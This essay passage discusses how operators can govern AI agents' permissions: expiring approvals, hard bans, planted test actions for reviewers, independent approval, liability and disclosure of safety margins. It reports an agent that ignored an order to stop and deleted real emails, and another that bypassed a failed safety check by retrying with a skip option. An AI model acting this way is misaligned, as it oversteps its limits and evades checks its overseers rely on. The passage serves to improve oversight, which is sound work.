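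A longer expiry date on an agent's permissions can reveal added exposure that has built up through many small decisions. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends that security teams keep a table of what their agents may do, with an accountable person, an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision. When a permission expires, the manager could see, for example, that the agent now handles five times as much money as it did at the last review.

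Reviews take time, and people may renew permissions without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired. The renewal form should therefore show how the agent's work has changed, and the permission should lapse if nobody responds. For a few essential jobs, such as processing urgent medical orders, a sudden lapse could do more harm than the agent would, so someone needs to be ready to take over.

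### Actions that are never allowed

Some actions can be off limits whatever the agent's record. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes 1,200 test runs with five models. Researchers varied the pressure on the agent, the strength of its rules and whether it could take an unsafe action. Agents never lost control in the runs with no unsafe action available. This is partly true by definition, but the researchers also found that pressure to reach a goal had a fairly small effect compared with the other two factors. Removing a dangerous tool may therefore do more to prevent loss of control than reducing the pressure on the agent and instructing it well.

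The software has to enforce the prohibition, because an agent may not follow an instruction. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting emails from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. If the agent had had read-only access, it couldn't have deleted the emails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader form of this restriction called sandboxing, which limits how an agent can affect the outside world, for example by restricting whether it can edit files or post online.

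OpenAI used a mixture of fixed rules for its Operator agent, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences and actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent refused some high-risk tasks. When it refuses, people have to do valuable work themselves, including work that the agent might have done more safely.

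A ban also fails if the software doesn't recognise the action. Yan built a system that sorted tools into categories and found that a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, while blocking 4% that it shouldn't have. Agents may also get around a ban. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that failed a safety check while deploying software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Giving the agent an account that can't perform the action, and making sure the operator can't move the work to a different agent, is more reliable.

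### Planted test actions

A company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous action among the agent's real actions. Weber and Taneja recommend this test because a low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who had repeatedly seen an AI system succeed saw less value in continuing to check it.

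Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of developers. Those who gave their agents more autonomy generally approved actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. The survey can't show whether the greater autonomy or the less careful review came first, but it suggests that reviewers may be least careful where agents have the most freedom.

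Operators can also use the results to correct the agent's recorded error rate. Suppose a reviewer records errors on 0.2% of refunds but catches only 8 of 20 planted mistakes. If real mistakes are equally hard to find, the true error rate is about 0.5%, which is no longer under the limit. But with only 20 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1%.

Planted actions test whether reviewers are paying attention, but they also use up some of that attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a guardrail that sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer gets tired. This conclusion comes from a model, but too many planted actions could plausibly tire reviewers in the same way. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted actions. The software must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it, because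 carrying it out could cause real harm.

### Independent approval

The manager who saves money when an agent gets wider permissions shouldn't be the only person who approves them. Shajari points out that organisations already divide some duties between employees so that nobody has too much control, and suggests independent approval as the equivalent for AI agents. For example, the shop's manager could request a higher refund limit, and someone in charge of fraud losses could decide whether to grant it.

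The request should include a forecast of how many refunds the agent will handle and how large they will be. The forecast gives the approver something specific to judge and researchers a baseline for measuring the offset. If the forecast is 1,200 refunds a month and the agent is soon making 3,000, the approval should no longer apply.

Little direct evidence shows that independent approval reduces offsetting. Regulators controlled the successful ETOPS limits, but several other features could explain that success. An outside approver may know too little about the work, or may reject everything because they would be blamed for a failure and gain nothing from a success. An approver who reports to the manager isn't really independent. One compromise is to judge approvers on both the losses they allow and the time they take to decide.

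### Liability for the operator

If operators have to pay for the harm their agents cause, they have a reason to consider everyone's losses when they choose how much work to assign. In the earlier model, an operator that bore the full loss caused less harm than one that bore a quarter of it, both before and after the guardrail was introduced, even though the offset was much larger for the operator that bore the full loss.

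Liability doesn't require anyone to predict which tasks are dangerous, and it still works when the agent's permissions change. But someone has to show who caused the loss, which is difficult when several agents share a task. Bhatia and Neuman describe a person whose agent pays a deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then asks for far more personal data than it should, so a security system stops the application and the person loses the deposit. Although the security system worked correctly, it is unclear which company should remedy the loss.

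Small companies may also be unable to pay for a large loss, and insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful unless the premium depends on what the agent does. Strict liability could discourage companies from keeping detailed logs, because the logs might help someone sue them. A law could counter this by requiring logs, or by presuming the operator was at fault if it didn't keep any.

### Should operators see the margin?

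Hiding the safety margin might reduce the offset, since Hedlund argued that people compensate only for protection they notice. An operator who doesn't know that an agent is close to a promotion also can't give it easy tasks to speed up the promotion.

The margin would be hard to keep hidden for long. Operators see how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it asks for approval, so they can judge for themselves how safe it is. Teams at Google came to rely too heavily on Chubby in this way, without a dashboard indicating that they could trust it.

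A developer can honestly hide the size of a safety margin if it says that the limit includes one. For example, it can set a refund limit below the highest level that its tests would support. Engineers similarly often set a bridge's weight limit well below the weight that would make it collapse, and drivers don't need to know the exact difference. It would be dishonest to claim that an agent was more dangerous than the tests showed, or to secretly loosen its permissions while the operator remained responsible for its mistakes.

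Operators also need accurate information to make good decisions. An operator who overestimates the danger may keep using employees who make more mistakes than the agent, and operators can't arrange for staff to take over if they don't know that a limit is about to tighten. A hidden limit is easier to justify in a temporary study if every team agrees beforehand that its limits may change without notice and an independent board can stop the study when losses rise.

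For ordinary use, it seems better to show operators what the agent may do, what evidence supports this and what would change the limit, rather than a general trust score. Similarly, where companies describe an agent as having "verified" what a user wants, Bhatia and Neuman recommend showing an estimate and its uncertainty instead, because nobody can fully verify this. The shop's dashboard could also list the kinds of work the agent's record doesn't cover, such as disputed refunds.
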